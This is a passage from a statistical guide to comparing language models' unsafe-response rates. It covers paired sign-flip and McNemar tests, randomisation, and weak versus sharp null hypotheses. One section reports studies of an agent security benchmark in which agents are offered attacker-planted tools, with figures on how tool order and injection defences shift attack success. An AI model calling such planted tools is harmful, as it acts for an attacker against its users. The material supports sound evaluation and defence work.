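Two of Shen and colleagues' results are at or near these limits. When Qwen3-8B had to choose the most urgent clinical problem, it got seven cases wrong under the harder version that it had previously got right, and corrected none, giving a p-value of 0.016, the lowest possible with seven discordant pairs. Their comparison of GPT-5 with DeepSeek on the cases with contradictions gave p = 0.039, which is what an 8-to-1 split gives. One more case against DeepSeek would have made the split 8 to 2 and the p-value 0.11.

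The same minimum p-value applies to severity grades, where k is the number of prompts with a nonzero difference. Grades can separate two unsafe responses, so they often leave fewer ties and allow lower p-values. A cut-off of 0.001 requires at least 11 nonzero differences, and if there are exactly 11, all must favor the same model.

### Drawing patterns at random

The number of patterns doubles with each nonzero difference, so 30 differences have more than a billion patterns and 200 have about 10⁶⁰. For safe-or-unsafe marks, the binomial formula gives the counts without listing every pattern. For whole-number grades, a computer can also avoid listing them by adding one prompt at a time and tracking how many patterns lead to each possible sum. With 200 prompts and differences of up to 3, it has to track at most 1,201 sums.

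For other scores, such as averages over several responses, evaluators usually draw a random selection of patterns. This is the Monte Carlo version of the test. The computer tosses a coin for each prompt, flips the signs accordingly, records the sum, and repeats this m times. If k of the m sums are at least as far from zero as the observed one, then

p = (k + 1)/(m + 1).

The extra 1 stands for the observed pattern. If the null hypothesis is true, that pattern is one more random draw, so there are m + 1 draws and the observed one is equally likely to have any rank among them. The chance that at most k of the others are as extreme is therefore (k + 1)/(m + 1), or slightly less if some sums are tied. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) makes the equivalent point that k/m is the correct p-value if the observed arrangement is included among the random ones, so that k and m both count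 it.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that leaving out the 1 and using k/m makes false positives more common, even though k/m is an unbiased estimate of the p-value that the evaluator would get from unlimited draws. Suppose that m is 20. Then k/m is 0.05 or less if k is 0 or 1. Under the null hypothesis, k is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 20, so the false-positive rate is 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly twice the intended 5%.

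With 10,000 draws, the same mistake raises the rate only from 5% to 5.01%. It matters more when someone runs many tests. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random draws per gene. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero, and no later correction for the number of tests could remove them. A true p-value cannot be zero, because the observed pattern is at least as extreme as itself.

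The formula with the extra 1 gives a slightly too large p-value when the draws can repeat, since some of them may reproduce the observed pattern. Phipson and Smyth calculate that with 1,000 other possible values of the test statistic, it turns a p-value of 0.05 into roughly 0.051. The error is larger when there are very few possible values, but the evaluator can then go through every pattern instead.

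Random draws also make the p-value vary a little from run to run. For the eight-prompt example, 10,000 draws would usually give a figure between 0.073 and 0.083, while 1,000 draws could easily give 0.065 or 0.09. If the result is close to the cut-off, the solution is to draw more patterns. Rerunning the program until it gives a lower figure would invalidate the test.

### Why the swaps stay within each prompt

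A standard test for two separate groups pools the responses from both models, shuffles the labels "A" and "B" among them, and recalculates the gap. This ignores the pairing of responses by prompt. One shuffle might give A both responses to a hard prompt and B both responses to an easy one. The recalculated gap would then partly reflect the difference in difficulty between those prompts, which doesn't contribute to the real gap because both models answered every prompt.

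In the 200-prompt example, 78 of the 400 responses were unsafe, 46 from A and 32 from B. If the evaluator shuffles the model labels across prompts, a gap of 14 or more turns up about 10% of the time. If the evaluator swaps labels only within each prompt, a gap that large turns up 1.6% of the time. The percentages differ because both models failed on 24 of the prompts.

The pooled method can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. In the eight-prompt example, there are 12,870 ways to divide the 16 grades equally between the models, and 494 of them give a gap of 9 or more in either direction. The resulting p-value of 0.038 is significant, although the paired test gives 0.078. The p-values differ because the two grades for the same prompt happened to be further apart, on average, than two grades picked at random from the 16. Shuffling across prompts therefore understates how much the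 gap could vary by chance.

### From Darwin's maize to language models

In *The Design of Experiments* (1935), Fisher applied the sign-flip test to an experiment by Charles Darwin. Darwin had grown 15 pairs of maize plants, each with one cross-fertilised and one self-fertilised plant of the same age, to see whether cross-fertilised plants grew taller. They did in 13 of the pairs, and the height differences across all 15 added up to 314 eighths of an inch. Fisher found that 863 of the 32,768 possible sign patterns gave a sum at least that high. Doubling that count to cover both directions gave a p-value of 5.27%. The usual t test, which assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, gave 4.97%.

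The two results fall on opposite sides of the 5% threshold, but Fisher considered them nearly the same and concluded that the experiment was "scarcely sufficient to stand alone". He presented the sign-flip calculation as a check on the t test, not a replacement for it. In a later edition, he complained that others had made extravagant claims for tests of this kind. He also pointed out that Darwin had not assigned the plants to their positions at random, which matters for the test's validity.

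In Fisher's data, the p-value depends heavily on whether the test uses the signs of the differences or their sizes. The 13-to-2 split gives an exact McNemar p-value of 0.007, while Fisher found 0.053 from the heights. His value is higher because the two negative differences were among the larger ones. Of the 105 ways to make exactly two of the differences negative, 94 would have produced a higher sum than the real one. The experiment was good evidence that cross-fertilised plants usually grow taller than their partners, but weaker evidence about the average difference in height.

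E. J. G. Pitman developed a broader theory in *Significance Tests Which May Be Applied to Samples from Any Populations* (1937), which built tests from the observed values without assuming a particular distribution. Basu later called one variant of Fisher's test the forerunner of all nonparametric tests (those that make no such assumption), but concluded that Fisher's test was "not logically viable".

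The yes-or-no version originated separately in psychology. In *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, McNemar (1947) gave two formulas for judging the difference between two percentages that are not independent, and noted that one was equivalent to a chi-square test.

For decades the sign-flip test was too laborious for everyday use, and Fisher called its arithmetic tedious. According to Phipson and Smyth, Dwass was the first to study drawing permutations at random, in 1957, and his paper included an exact formula for the p-value that later researchers largely forgot. Noreen's textbook *Computer-Intensive Methods for Testing Hypotheses* (1989) popularised the method under the name "approximate randomisation".

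Researchers in language processing adopted the sign-flip test because many of their measures have no simple formula for the standard error. *More Accurate Tests for the Statistical Significance of Result Differences* (Yeh, 2000) recommended it for measures such as the F-score, which combines two kinds of accuracy. *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT* (Riezler and Maxwell, 2005) recommended it for machine translation.

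Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, used Riezler and Maxwell's version of the test to study whether grammatical mistakes in a prompt make a model's answers more biased. In one experiment, they compared two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one fine-tuned on prompts with mistakes and the other on the same prompts without them. For each test item, they put the answer options in both orders, drew five responses for each order, and combined the ten responses into one value. They then swapped the two models' values on each item with probability one half, repeated this swapping step 10,000 times, and calculated p = (k + 1)/10,001. Responses to the same item are likely to resemble one another, so flipping the sign of each response separately would have overstated the amount of independent evidence.

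Marcuzzi and colleagues also tested whether mistakes in the prompt affected one copy more than the other. They calculated how much each copy's value on each item changed when they added mistakes, then applied the test to the difference between the two changes. On a set of questions about gender stereotypes, the bias score rose by 13.9 points for the copy trained on clean prompts and fell by 4.0 points for the other, a significant difference.

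On two other test sets, the copy trained with mistakes scored 2.4 points lower than the other copy when the prompts contained many errors. The scores were 31.6 and 34.0 on the first set, which tests how models interpret pronouns, and 34.2 and 36.6 on the second, which tests decisions about people. Only the first gap was significant. Equal average gaps can have different p-values because the p-value also depends on the number of items and how consistently the difference goes in the same direction across them.

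## What makes the test valid when no prompt was assigned at random

The sign-flip test treats the sign of the difference between two models on each prompt as a fair coin toss. In a clinical trial with paired patients, the experimenter actually tosses a coin to decide which patient in each pair gets the new drug. When two models are compared on the same prompts, both answer every prompt, so there is nothing to assign. *On the term "randomization test"* (Hemerik, 2023) quotes Fisher's claim that "the physical act of randomisation" was necessary for the validity of any significance test. By that standard, no sign-flip test on a shared list of prompts would be valid.

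Box and Andersen took a looser view in a 1953 paper that Hemerik also quotes, pointing out that the calculation works without randomisation if the observations are exchangeable. An evaluator who compares two models on a fixed list of prompts has to argue for exchangeability, which a coin toss would have guaranteed under the null hypothesis.

### Randomisation tests and their look-alikes

Zhang and Zhao (2023), in *What is a randomization test?*, reserve the name "randomisation test" for a test whose validity rests on something that an experimenter physically randomised. They call every other test a quasi-randomisation test, even if the arithmetic is the same. Suppose one researcher pairs up patients and tosses a coin in each pair to assign the treatments, while another finds patients who have already had one treatment or the other and matches them into similar-looking pairs. Both can swap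 the treatments within each pair and calculate a p-value in the same way. But the patients in a pair may differ in some way that nobody has thought of, and only the first researcher's coin tosses protect against such differences.

Comparing two models has one advantage over comparing matched patients, which is that both models get exactly the same prompt. But other conditions may differ between the models' runs, such as the day, the server and the version of the test software. If these differences affect the results, the results are not exchangeable even when the models are equally safe.

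Zhang and Zhao also distinguish the randomness an experimenter introduces from the randomness an analyst adds afterwards. Drawing 10,000 sign patterns by computer is the second kind. It saves computing time but does not justify flipping the signs. The "paired approximate randomization test" that Marcuzzi and colleagues used is named after such draws, so in Zhang and Zhao's terms it is a quasi-randomisation test. So is the "LLM shuffle test" in *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks 13 language models by the performance of the code they write. The test shuffles the labels that show which model wrote which solution.

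Hemerik and Goeman use Fisher's tea-tasting experiment to show what physical randomisation achieves. A woman claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher gave her eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and she had to pick out the four with the milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so if she can't taste the difference, her chance of choosing the right four is 1/70, or 1.4%. This is true even if she always picks the first four cups, because the experimenter chose the order at random.

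Hemerik and Goeman contrast this with another of Fisher's examples, which compares the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen. Researchers can't assign nationality at random, so the test relies on drawing the men at random from their populations. Its null hypothesis is that all 200 heights come from the same distribution. Hemerik and Goeman call this a permutation test, which they treat as a separate class from randomisation tests. Zhang and Zhao use "permutation" only to describe the calculation, so for them a test can be both. Hemerik traces "randomisation test" back to 1937 and "permutation test" to 1952. He finds that by the 1970s statisticians had nearly agreed on a narrow meaning for "randomisation test", but that many have since used it for any test that rearranges data. A reader therefore has to check what, if anything, the researchers randomised.

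The two justifications also lead to different rules about which rearrangements a test may use. A randomisation test uses the assignments that could have happened. If Fisher had ruled out one of the 70 orders beforehand, he could have run the same test with 69. A test that relies on exchangeability needs a correction if its rearrangements don't form a mathematical group.

Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*, give an example with four exchangeable results. The analyst adds the first two and compares their sum with the same sum under two rearrangements, both of which move the last two results to the front. The observed sum is larger than both alternatives half the time, so the p-value is 1/3 half the time, when a valid test would give that value at most a third of the time. Ramdas and colleagues correct this by drawing one arrangement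 from the list at random and undoing it before making the comparisons.

### A hospital trial with seven p-values

Zhang and Zhao reanalysed a trial at a hospital in Melbourne to show how much the choice of what to shuffle can matter. The trial tested the effect of ending weekend allied health services. All six wards had the service in the first month, and one more ward lost it in each of the next six months, in an order the researchers had drawn at random. The outcome was the logarithm of each patient's length of stay, and the null hypothesis was that ending the service affected no patient's stay.

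Only the order of the wards was random, and six wards have 720 possible orders. Zhang and Zhao took the difference in average log stay between patients with and without the service, and recalculated it for each order. The one-sided p-value was 0.083 (60 of the 720 orders). Using the same data and statistic, they then shuffled patients' arrival months, their wards, or combinations of these with the order of the wards. Five of these six quasi-randomisation tests gave p-values of 0.0000 to four decimal places, and the sixth gave 0.0029.

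Shuffling the months is valid only if each patient could just as well have arrived in any other month, which is doubtful for seasonal illnesses. Shuffling the wards ignores their different specialties. Both shuffles also assume that the hospital assigned a treatment to each patient separately, when it had assigned treatments only to six wards.

The larger p-value doesn't show that ending the service had no effect. When Zhang and Zhao used a statistic that adjusted for differences between wards, the randomisation test gave p = 0.0042, and when they also adjusted for the month, it gave p = 0.0069. The test is valid with any of these statistics, so an analyst who chooses a better one in advance gains power without making the test invalid.

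The quasi-randomisation tests were much more sensitive to the choice. Shuffling the wards gave 90% confidence intervals of 0.30 to 0.42 for the simple difference and 0.04 to 0.19 after adjusting for ward, which do not overlap. With both adjustments, however, shuffling the months gave an interval of 0.09 to 0.23, close to the randomisation test's 0.06 to 0.31. A quasi-randomisation test can therefore work well if the analyst has accounted for whatever else affects the outcome.

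An evaluator could easily repeat the mistake with models. Suppose a laboratory randomly assigns three days to model A and three to model B, then runs a test that swaps the models' results prompt by prompt. The test treats every prompt as separately randomised, although the laboratory randomised only the six days.

### What an evaluator can randomise

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices a model makes while writing a response. If the evaluator uses a new, independent seed for every response, this randomness can justify the flips. The null hypothesis is then that on each prompt, both models have the same probability p of an unsafe response. The chance that only A fails is p(1 − p), the same as the chance that only B fails. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) uses this reasoning to compare a model's responses to two versions of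 a prompt. If both versions produce the same distribution of responses, independent responses are exchangeable and the permutation p-value is valid.

Rejecting this hypothesis shows that the models differ on at least one of the tested prompts. It shows nothing about other prompts, because the seeds did not determine which prompts were tested. Evaluators also can't always set a seed. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) notes that OpenAI's API offered no way to do so, so an evaluator had to trust that the responses were independent draws. If each model always gives the same response to a given prompt, changing the seed has no effect, and a single discordant pair disproves the null hypothesis without any test.

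If an evaluator runs model A on Monday and model B on Saturday, any effect of the day becomes part of the measured difference between them. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics task ten times at each of many time points. The average score varied with the day of the week, and the pattern over the day differed between weekdays. *Agents of Discovery* found that GPT-4.1's average performance was fairly stable over five days, although responses came faster at the weekend. *The Randomness Floor* (2026) found a small but statistically significant drift over long runs, probably due to changes in hardware state or numerical precision, and recommends shuffling the order of prompts. The evidence that timing matters is mixed, but randomising the order takes very little effort.

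The evaluator can set aside two time slots for each prompt and toss a coin to decide which model gets the first. The null hypothesis is that the mark in each slot would have been the same whichever model had answered. Under that hypothesis, the coin toss justifies swapping the two models' marks, so this is a genuine randomisation test. The evaluator has to toss the coin separately for each prompt, because if a single toss decides which model runs through the whole list first, only two assignments are possible and the two-sided p-value is always 1.

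Even this design randomises only the time at which each model answers. Each model's training, system prompt and filters always come together, so a significant result shows that the two systems behave differently as a whole, but not which component is responsible. To find that out, the evaluator would have to change one component and leave the rest alone.

Red-teamers who write their attacks during a conversation adapt to the model's answers, so two models will not receive the same prompts. The evaluator can instead randomly assign a model to each session, without telling the red-teamer which one. The null hypothesis is that every session would have had the same outcome with either model. This design resembles an ordinary clinical trial, with sessions in place of patients.

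The test can be valid even if the red-teamers aren't a random sample, but the conclusion then covers only the sessions that took place. The test also assumes that one session doesn't affect another. If a red-teamer finds a weakness in A and tries it on B an hour later, the outcome for B depends on the earlier assignment. Zhang and Zhao call this interference, which can make it impossible to work out what would have happened under some of the other assignments.

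The method of assignment limits how small the p-value can be. With eight sessions, four for each model, there are 70 possible assignments, so the smallest one-sided p-value is 1/70. Tossing a coin for each session gives 256 possible assignments and a minimum of 1/256. Hemerik and Goeman simulated a trial with eight subjects and a large treatment effect. At a significance level of 0.01, the balanced design could never detect the effect, while a design close to independent coin tosses detected it 70% of the time. At 0.05, the balanced design detected it 97% of the time and the other design 93%.

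Random assignment can also produce unbalanced groups, for example if most of the experienced red-teamers get model A. Zhang and Zhao describe a trial of ten women and ten men in which only two women get the treatment. The analyst can compare the result only with assignments that also treat exactly two women, which removes any bias from the imbalance. An evaluator could likewise use only assignments that give model A the same number of experienced red-teamers.

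### How much an irrelevant setting can change

Some settings affect the results even though no one would mention them in a claim about safety. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, studied one in Agent Security Bench, a set of 400 test cases. In each case, a model that can use software tools is also offered a tool planted by an attacker. The unsafe rate is the share of cases in which the model calls the planted tool. The benchmark's code keeps the tools in a Python set, which has no fixed order, so the order the model sees depends on a number called the hash seed. Python draws a new hash seed each time the program starts, and the seed is unrelated to the model's own sampling.

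Bounite and Iklassov ran seven open-weight models on a server where repeating a run with the same hash seed reproduced every verdict. Changing only the hash seed changed up to 17% of the verdicts for Llama 3.1 8B, and between 2.3% and 9.5% on average for the other six models. Llama's unsafe rate moved by at most 5 percentage points, because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. The seed affected verdicts by changing the order of the tools. In the 5,439 comparisons where two seeds produced the same order for a case, the verdict never changed. The researchers could not isolate the effect in commercial models, because even two identical runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash disagreed on 13.8% of the verdicts.

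Listing the tools in one fixed order makes the results repeatable, but they still depend on which order is chosen. Llama's unsafe rate was 48.2% with the tools in alphabetical order and 29.5% in reverse order. The attackers' tools in this benchmark all have names beginning with a capital letter, which computers sort ahead of lower-case letters, so alphabetical order puts them first. Of the 93 verdicts that changed, 84 were attacks that succeeded only in alphabetical order. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for this comparison of a model with itself. An evaluator who unknowingly used a different order for each of two models would have attributed the gap to the models.

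The order of the tools can also affect a comparison in which both models see the same order. With the tools in reverse order, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B had unsafe rates 0.4 points apart. In alphabetical order, Llama's rate was 12.6 points higher than Mistral Nemo's. The right order depends on the threat model. If an attacker can choose where the planted tool appears, the relevant unsafe rate for Llama is the 48.2% at the worst position.

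A shared hash seed also weakens a test that flips each case separately, because a new seed reorders the tools in every case at once. Averaged over the seven models, the variance of the unsafe rate between seeds was 1.7 times what it would be if the cases varied independently.

### Drawing the order at random

Bounite and Iklassov replaced Python's order with one that the evaluator controls. Their framework, TARE, uses a key, which is a long random number, to calculate a separate random tool order for each case. With the key fixed, changing the hash seed did not affect any verdict for any of the seven models. A new key still changes some verdicts, but the evaluator draws the key at random and can average the results over several keys. Over twelve keys, Llama's average unsafe rate was 38.1%, between the rates for the two fixed orders.

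The benefit of averaging is easy to calculate. If an attack succeeds with probability p under a random key, two runs disagree on that case with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single verdict. With n cases that vary independently and K runs, the variance of the average unsafe rate is therefore

I/(2nK),

where I is the average share of cases on which two runs disagree. For Llama, I is 13.6% and n is 400. The tool order alone then gives a single run a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and an average over eight runs one of about 0.5 points.

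Random keys also make a randomisation test possible. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a defence, such as an added warning, lowers a model's unsafe rate by making six runs with the defence and six without, each with its own key. Under the null hypothesis, the defence changes nothing, so any six of the twelve runs could equally well have been labelled "defended". There are 924 ways to choose those six, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/924, or 0.0022. With four runs in each group, the minimum is 0.029.

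The test relabels whole runs, so it doesn't matter whether the cases within a run are related. But the runs must be alike in everything except the model, which is hard to ensure. On another benchmark, two copies of the same server with identical settings gave different results on 116 of 397 cases.

Bounite and Iklassov measured the test's power by adding artificial effects to real data. They split Llama's twelve runs at random into two groups of six and made a random set of attacks fail in every run of one group. They repeated this 2,000 times for each size of effect. The randomisation test detected a three-point reduction every time and a two-point reduction 74.5% of the time. McNemar's test on one run from each group detected the three-point reduction 29.5% of the time and the two-point reduction 12.8% of the time.

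A three-point effect is 12 of the 400 cases, but two ordinary runs of Llama with different keys disagree on about 54. Averaging removes much of that noise. However, the randomisation test had an advantage in this comparison because it used six times as many runs. All the splits also came from the same twelve runs, so Bounite and Iklassov describe the figures only as an illustration.

### Using the same keys for both systems

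Drawing separate keys for each group adds noise, because one group may get orders that happen to favour the attacker. Without a defence, Llama's unsafe rate was 1.6 points higher under the first six keys than under the next six. Bounite and Iklassov therefore also ran both systems under the same keys, so that each case had the same tool order in both. For each key, they subtracted one system's unsafe rate from the other's, then applied the sign-flip test to these differences. The smallest possible p-value is then 0.031 with six keys and 0.008 with eight. An evaluator could compare two models in the same way.

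The null hypothesis of this matched test is that the differences are independent and that each is distributed symmetrically around zero. Drawing the keys at random makes the differences independent but doesn't guarantee symmetry. The differences can be asymmetric even when the average effect is zero, for example if a defence helps slightly under most orders and does a lot of harm under a few. If the defence changed nothing and the server always gave the same result for the same input, every difference would be zero. Symmetry is therefore an assumption that the evaluator has to justify, as in a quasi-randomisation test.

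Bounite and Iklassov used the matched test on a defence that repeats the user's task after every tool result. In single runs of Llama, the defence lowered the unsafe rate by 4.5 points with one hash key and 1.8 with another. They then fixed an analysis in advance and ran it with eight new keys. The defence lowered the unsafe rate under all eight, by 3.5 to 6.0 points, and by 4.8 on average. The p-value was 0.016 after correcting for two comparisons. This is much better evidence than either single run, though they acknowledge that they did not publicly commit to their keys beforehand. An evaluator can do so by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the key before the runs and the key itself afterwards.

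### When someone may have chosen the settings

A randomisation test doesn't help if the evaluator didn't draw the settings at random. The developer of a defence could try twenty hash seeds and publish the most flattering result, or a programmer could have sorted the tools without considering safety. For these cases, Bounite and Iklassov propose a margin test, which assumes the worst about the settings.

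Each changed verdict moves a system's unsafe rate by one case. If new settings change a share m₁ of one system's verdicts and a share m₂ of the other's, the difference between their unsafe rates moves by at most m₁ + m₂, and by that much only if every change pushes it in the same direction. The evaluator must fix a second setting in advance or draw it at random, then run both systems under it and count the changed verdicts. The evaluator attributes the difference to the systems only if it exceeds m₁ + m₂ under both settings.

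For the defence that repeats the user's task, a second hash seed changed 59 of Llama's verdicts without the defence and 44 with it. The margin was (59 + 44)/400, or 25.8 points. The measured reductions were only 4.5 and 1.8 points, so the defence did not pass. A defence that wraps the task in a warning passed on Mistral Nemo, where it lowered the unsafe rate by 26.2 and 25.1 points and the margin was 6.2. Of 18 combinations of model and defence, 5 passed.

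The margin test misses many real effects, so failing it is not evidence that two systems are equally safe. It detected none of the planted reductions in Llama's unsafe rate, even at 10 points, and it rejected the repeated-task defence that the matched test later confirmed. A pass covers only settings that change no more verdicts than the second setting did. Across three to six hash seeds, the number of verdicts that changed at least once was 1.5 to 2.3 times the number that changed between two seeds.

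Assuming the worst is reasonable because changes in opposite directions usually, but not always, cancel out. They did with the hash seeds but not when the tools were sorted. Switching from reverse to alphabetical order changed 93 of Llama's 400 verdicts and 40 of about 395 for Mistral Nemo, which gives a margin of roughly 33 points. The gaps of 0.4 and 12.6 points between the two models are both well inside that margin, so these runs cannot establish which model is safer regardless of tool order.

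## Identical on every prompt or equal on average

Suppose that on half the prompts, model A has a 60% chance of giving an unsafe response and model B has a 10% chance. On the other half, the chances are reversed. Both models have an average unsafe rate of 35%, yet they differ on every prompt. Whether a test should reject "no difference" here depends on whether the null hypothesis is that the models have the same unsafe rate on every prompt or only the same average rate.

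The sharp null hypothesis is that the two models have the same distribution of responses on every prompt. The weak null hypothesis is only that their average unsafe rates are equal. Let pᵢ be A's chance of an unsafe response to prompt i, let qᵢ be B's, and let δᵢ = pᵢ − qᵢ. When responses are marked only as safe or unsafe, the sharp null means that every δᵢ is zero, and the weak null means that the average of the δᵢ is zero. The sharp null implies the weak null, but in the example above only the weak null is true.

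The distinction comes from the theory of experiments. *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (Wu and Ding, 2018) calls a null hypothesis sharp if it determines every outcome the researcher could not observe. If a fertiliser affects no plot of land, for example, each fertilised plot would have had the same yield without it. If the fertiliser only has no effect on average, we can't tell what any particular plot would have yielded. Fisher's test assumes no effect on any plot. Jerzy Neyman wanted to detect effects on the average, and *A Closer Look at Testing the "No-Treatment-Effect" Hypothesis in a Comparative Experiment* (2015) points out that a test aimed only at those effects may detect them more often. The two men fell out over this in 1935 in a dispute about standard layouts for field trials.

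Rejecting the sharp null shows that the models differ on at least one prompt, but not which model is worse overall. Rejecting the weak null supports the claim that their average rates differ, which is closer to what people mean by "B is safer". To make that claim, an evaluator needs a test that rarely gives a false positive when the averages are equal, even if the models differ on individual prompts. The sign-flip test was built for the sharp null, so its behaviour under the weak null has to be worked out separately.

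### On a fixed list of prompts

Let Dᵢ again be A's result minus B's on prompt i, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The flipped sums have a variance of ΣDᵢ². Averaged over the responses the models might have given, that is ΣE[Dᵢ²]. If the prompts are fixed and the outcomes on different prompts are independent, the true variance of the sum is

Σ(E[Dᵢ²] − δᵢ²).

The flips therefore overstate the variance by Σδᵢ². This excess is zero under the sharp null, but under the weak null it is positive whenever the models differ on at least one prompt, so the test tends to produce fewer false positives than the cut-off suggests.

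In the opening example, E[Dᵢ²] is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 and δᵢ² is 0.25. With 200 prompts, the flips have a variance of 116, but the true variance is 66, so a test at the 0.05 level would reject only about 1% of the time. With chances of 30% and 10% instead of 60% and 10%, it would reject nearly 4% of the time. Overestimating the variance also makes real differences harder to detect.

Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026) prove in *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null* that the exact McNemar test rejects a true weak null at most 5% of the time in matched-pair experiments with yes-or-no outcomes, if a fair coin toss assigns the treatment within each pair. This holds for any number of pairs. The one-sided test has the same guarantee, so a rejection can support a claim about the direction of the average effect.

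Their proof compares two random walks. The test compares the observed sum with a walk that takes one random step for each discordant pair. Under the weak null, effects in opposite directions partly offset each other, and the observed sum behaves like a walk with at most one step per discordant pair. A shorter walk is less likely to end far from zero.

This theorem applies when an evaluator tosses a coin for each prompt to decide which model gets which time slot. The weak null is then that swapping the models across those slots has no effect on average. The theorem doesn't cover two models that answer a shared list of prompts without this randomization, although the variance calculation supports the same conclusion.

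Earlier exact methods for the weak null computed a p-value for every set of individual effects that fitted the data and averaged zero, then used the largest. Sudijono and colleagues show that this is unnecessary when outcomes are yes-or-no. In their simulations of matched pairs, McNemar's test had about the same power as the earlier methods in most settings and much more when the outcome was rare.

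The guarantee doesn't extend to severity grades. One of their counterexamples can be adapted to six prompts. On four of them, either A or B is worse by two grades, with equal probability. On the fifth, A is always worse by one grade, and on the sixth, B is. The average difference is zero. A is worse on all four of the uncertain prompts with probability 1/16, or 6.25%. The sum is then 8, and only 3 of the 64 sign patterns give a sum that high, so the one-sided p-value is 0.047. At the 5% level, the test therefore gives a false positive at least 6.25% of the time. This is a small excess, but it shows that the test isn't always cautious, even if it tends to be.

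### When the prompts are a sample

A test of a claim about a target population has to allow for chance variation in the choice of prompts. If the evaluator draws the prompts independently at random from that population, each Dᵢ has variance E[D²] − (E[D])². Under the weak null the second term is zero, so the flips now have the right variance.

In large samples, the right variance is enough because the sum roughly follows a normal distribution. *Randomized Empirical Processes by Algebraic Groups, and Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses* (Dobler, 2019) gives the general result for paired data. The test is exact if the two results in a pair are exchangeable, or if swapping them and reversing both signs leaves their joint distribution unchanged. When only the averages are equal, the test is approximately correct in large samples.

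When each model gets a single safe-or-unsafe mark per prompt, the difference between their marks can only be 1, 0 or −1. If the average difference is zero, 1 and −1 must be equally likely. The differences are therefore symmetric, and the test is exact for any number of randomly drawn prompts.

Differences in severity grades, or in unsafe rates estimated from many responses, can average zero without being symmetric. Suppose B's unsafe rate is 5 points higher than A's on 95% of the prompts in the population, and A's is 95 points higher than B's on the other 5%. The average difference is zero, but a sample of 20 prompts has a 36% chance of containing none of the prompts on which A is worse. In that case, if the evaluator has measured each rate precisely, all 20 differences favour A and the p-value is about 0.000002. With 100 prompts, the test still gives a false positive about 12% of the time.

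This pattern is plausible in red teaming, where a model may be slightly better on most requests but have one serious weakness. Rearranging the 20 results cannot reveal a weakness that none of the 20 prompts tested.

### Dividing by the standard error

Some permutation tests get the weak null wrong even in very large samples. Suppose that models A and B answer separate lists of prompts, 100 for A and 900 for B, and that both have an average severity grade of 1. A's grades have a variance of 2 and B's have a variance of 0.5. The true variance of the difference between the averages is

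2/100 + 0.5/900 = 0.0206.

Shuffling the model labels mixes the grades together, so both groups then have a variance of about 0.65, weighted towards B's variance because B has more responses. The difference between the shuffled groups' means has a variance of 0.65/100 + 0.65/900 = 0.0072. This is far below the true variance of the difference, so the test gives a false positive about 25% of the time. Collecting ten times as many grades for each model doesn't help, because both variances shrink by the same factor. If A had the 900 prompts and B the 100, the false positive rate would be about 0.1%.

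The remedy is to studentise the test by dividing the difference by an estimate of its standard error and recalculating both for each shuffle. The true and shuffled values then have about the same spread in large samples. Wu and Ding cite Janssen, and Chung and Romano, among those who developed this approach for independent draws. They extend it to randomised experiments, where the studentised test keeps the exact guarantee under the sharp null and limits false positives under the weak null in large samples.

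Studentising doesn't change the p-value of the ordinary sign-flip test. Flipping signs leaves ΣDᵢ² unchanged, so a sign pattern with a larger sum also has a larger studentised value. Studentising therefore can't fix the skewed example with 20 prompts. It matters when the models answer separate lists of prompts, or when the evaluator draws different numbers of responses from each model and then shuffles them within prompts.

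In *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014), Peng Ding pointed out that a test of the weak null can in practice reject when Fisher's test of the sharp null does not. This is odd because models with different averages can't be identical on every prompt, so evidence against the weak null ought to be evidence against the sharp null as well.

For example, suppose two models answer the same 30 prompts, and only A gives an unsafe answer on 10 of them and only B on 3. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in unsafe rates runs from 1.3 to 45.4 percentage points, which excludes zero, but McNemar's test gives p = 0.052 in its chi-square version and 0.092 in its exact version. The interval uses a variance of 13 − 7²/30 = 11.4 for the sum of the differences because it measures variation around the observed average, while both versions of McNemar's test measure variation around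 zero and use the full 13.

The two results don't contradict each other, because failing to reject the sharp null doesn't show that it is true. But an evaluator who runs both tests and reports the more favourable one will get more false positives.

### Several responses to each prompt

When each model answers each prompt many times, an evaluator can shuffle individual responses between the models within each prompt, or swap the models' full sets of responses to a prompt. The two methods can give very different p-values.

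Suppose models A and B each give 240 responses to each of ten prompts. On seven prompts, A's unsafe rate is 60% and B's is 40%. On the other three, the rates are reversed. A's average rate is 54% and B's is 46%, a difference of 8 points.

If the evaluator shuffles responses within prompts, the difference on one prompt has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 2/240 = 0.00208. The average over ten prompts has a standard error of √(0.00208/10), or 1.44 points. The observed difference is about 5.5 standard errors from zero, which would almost never happen by chance.

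If the evaluator flips whole prompts, the p-value depends only on the 7-to-3 split, because all ten differences are the same size. Of the 1,024 sign patterns, 352 are at least as uneven, so p = 0.34.

Both calculations are correct. Shuffling responses tests for a difference on these ten prompts, where A almost certainly has a higher average unsafe rate. Flipping whole prompts tests whether that difference extends to similar prompts, provided the ten are a fair sample. It might not, because a new set of ten could easily have contained more prompts on which B does worse.

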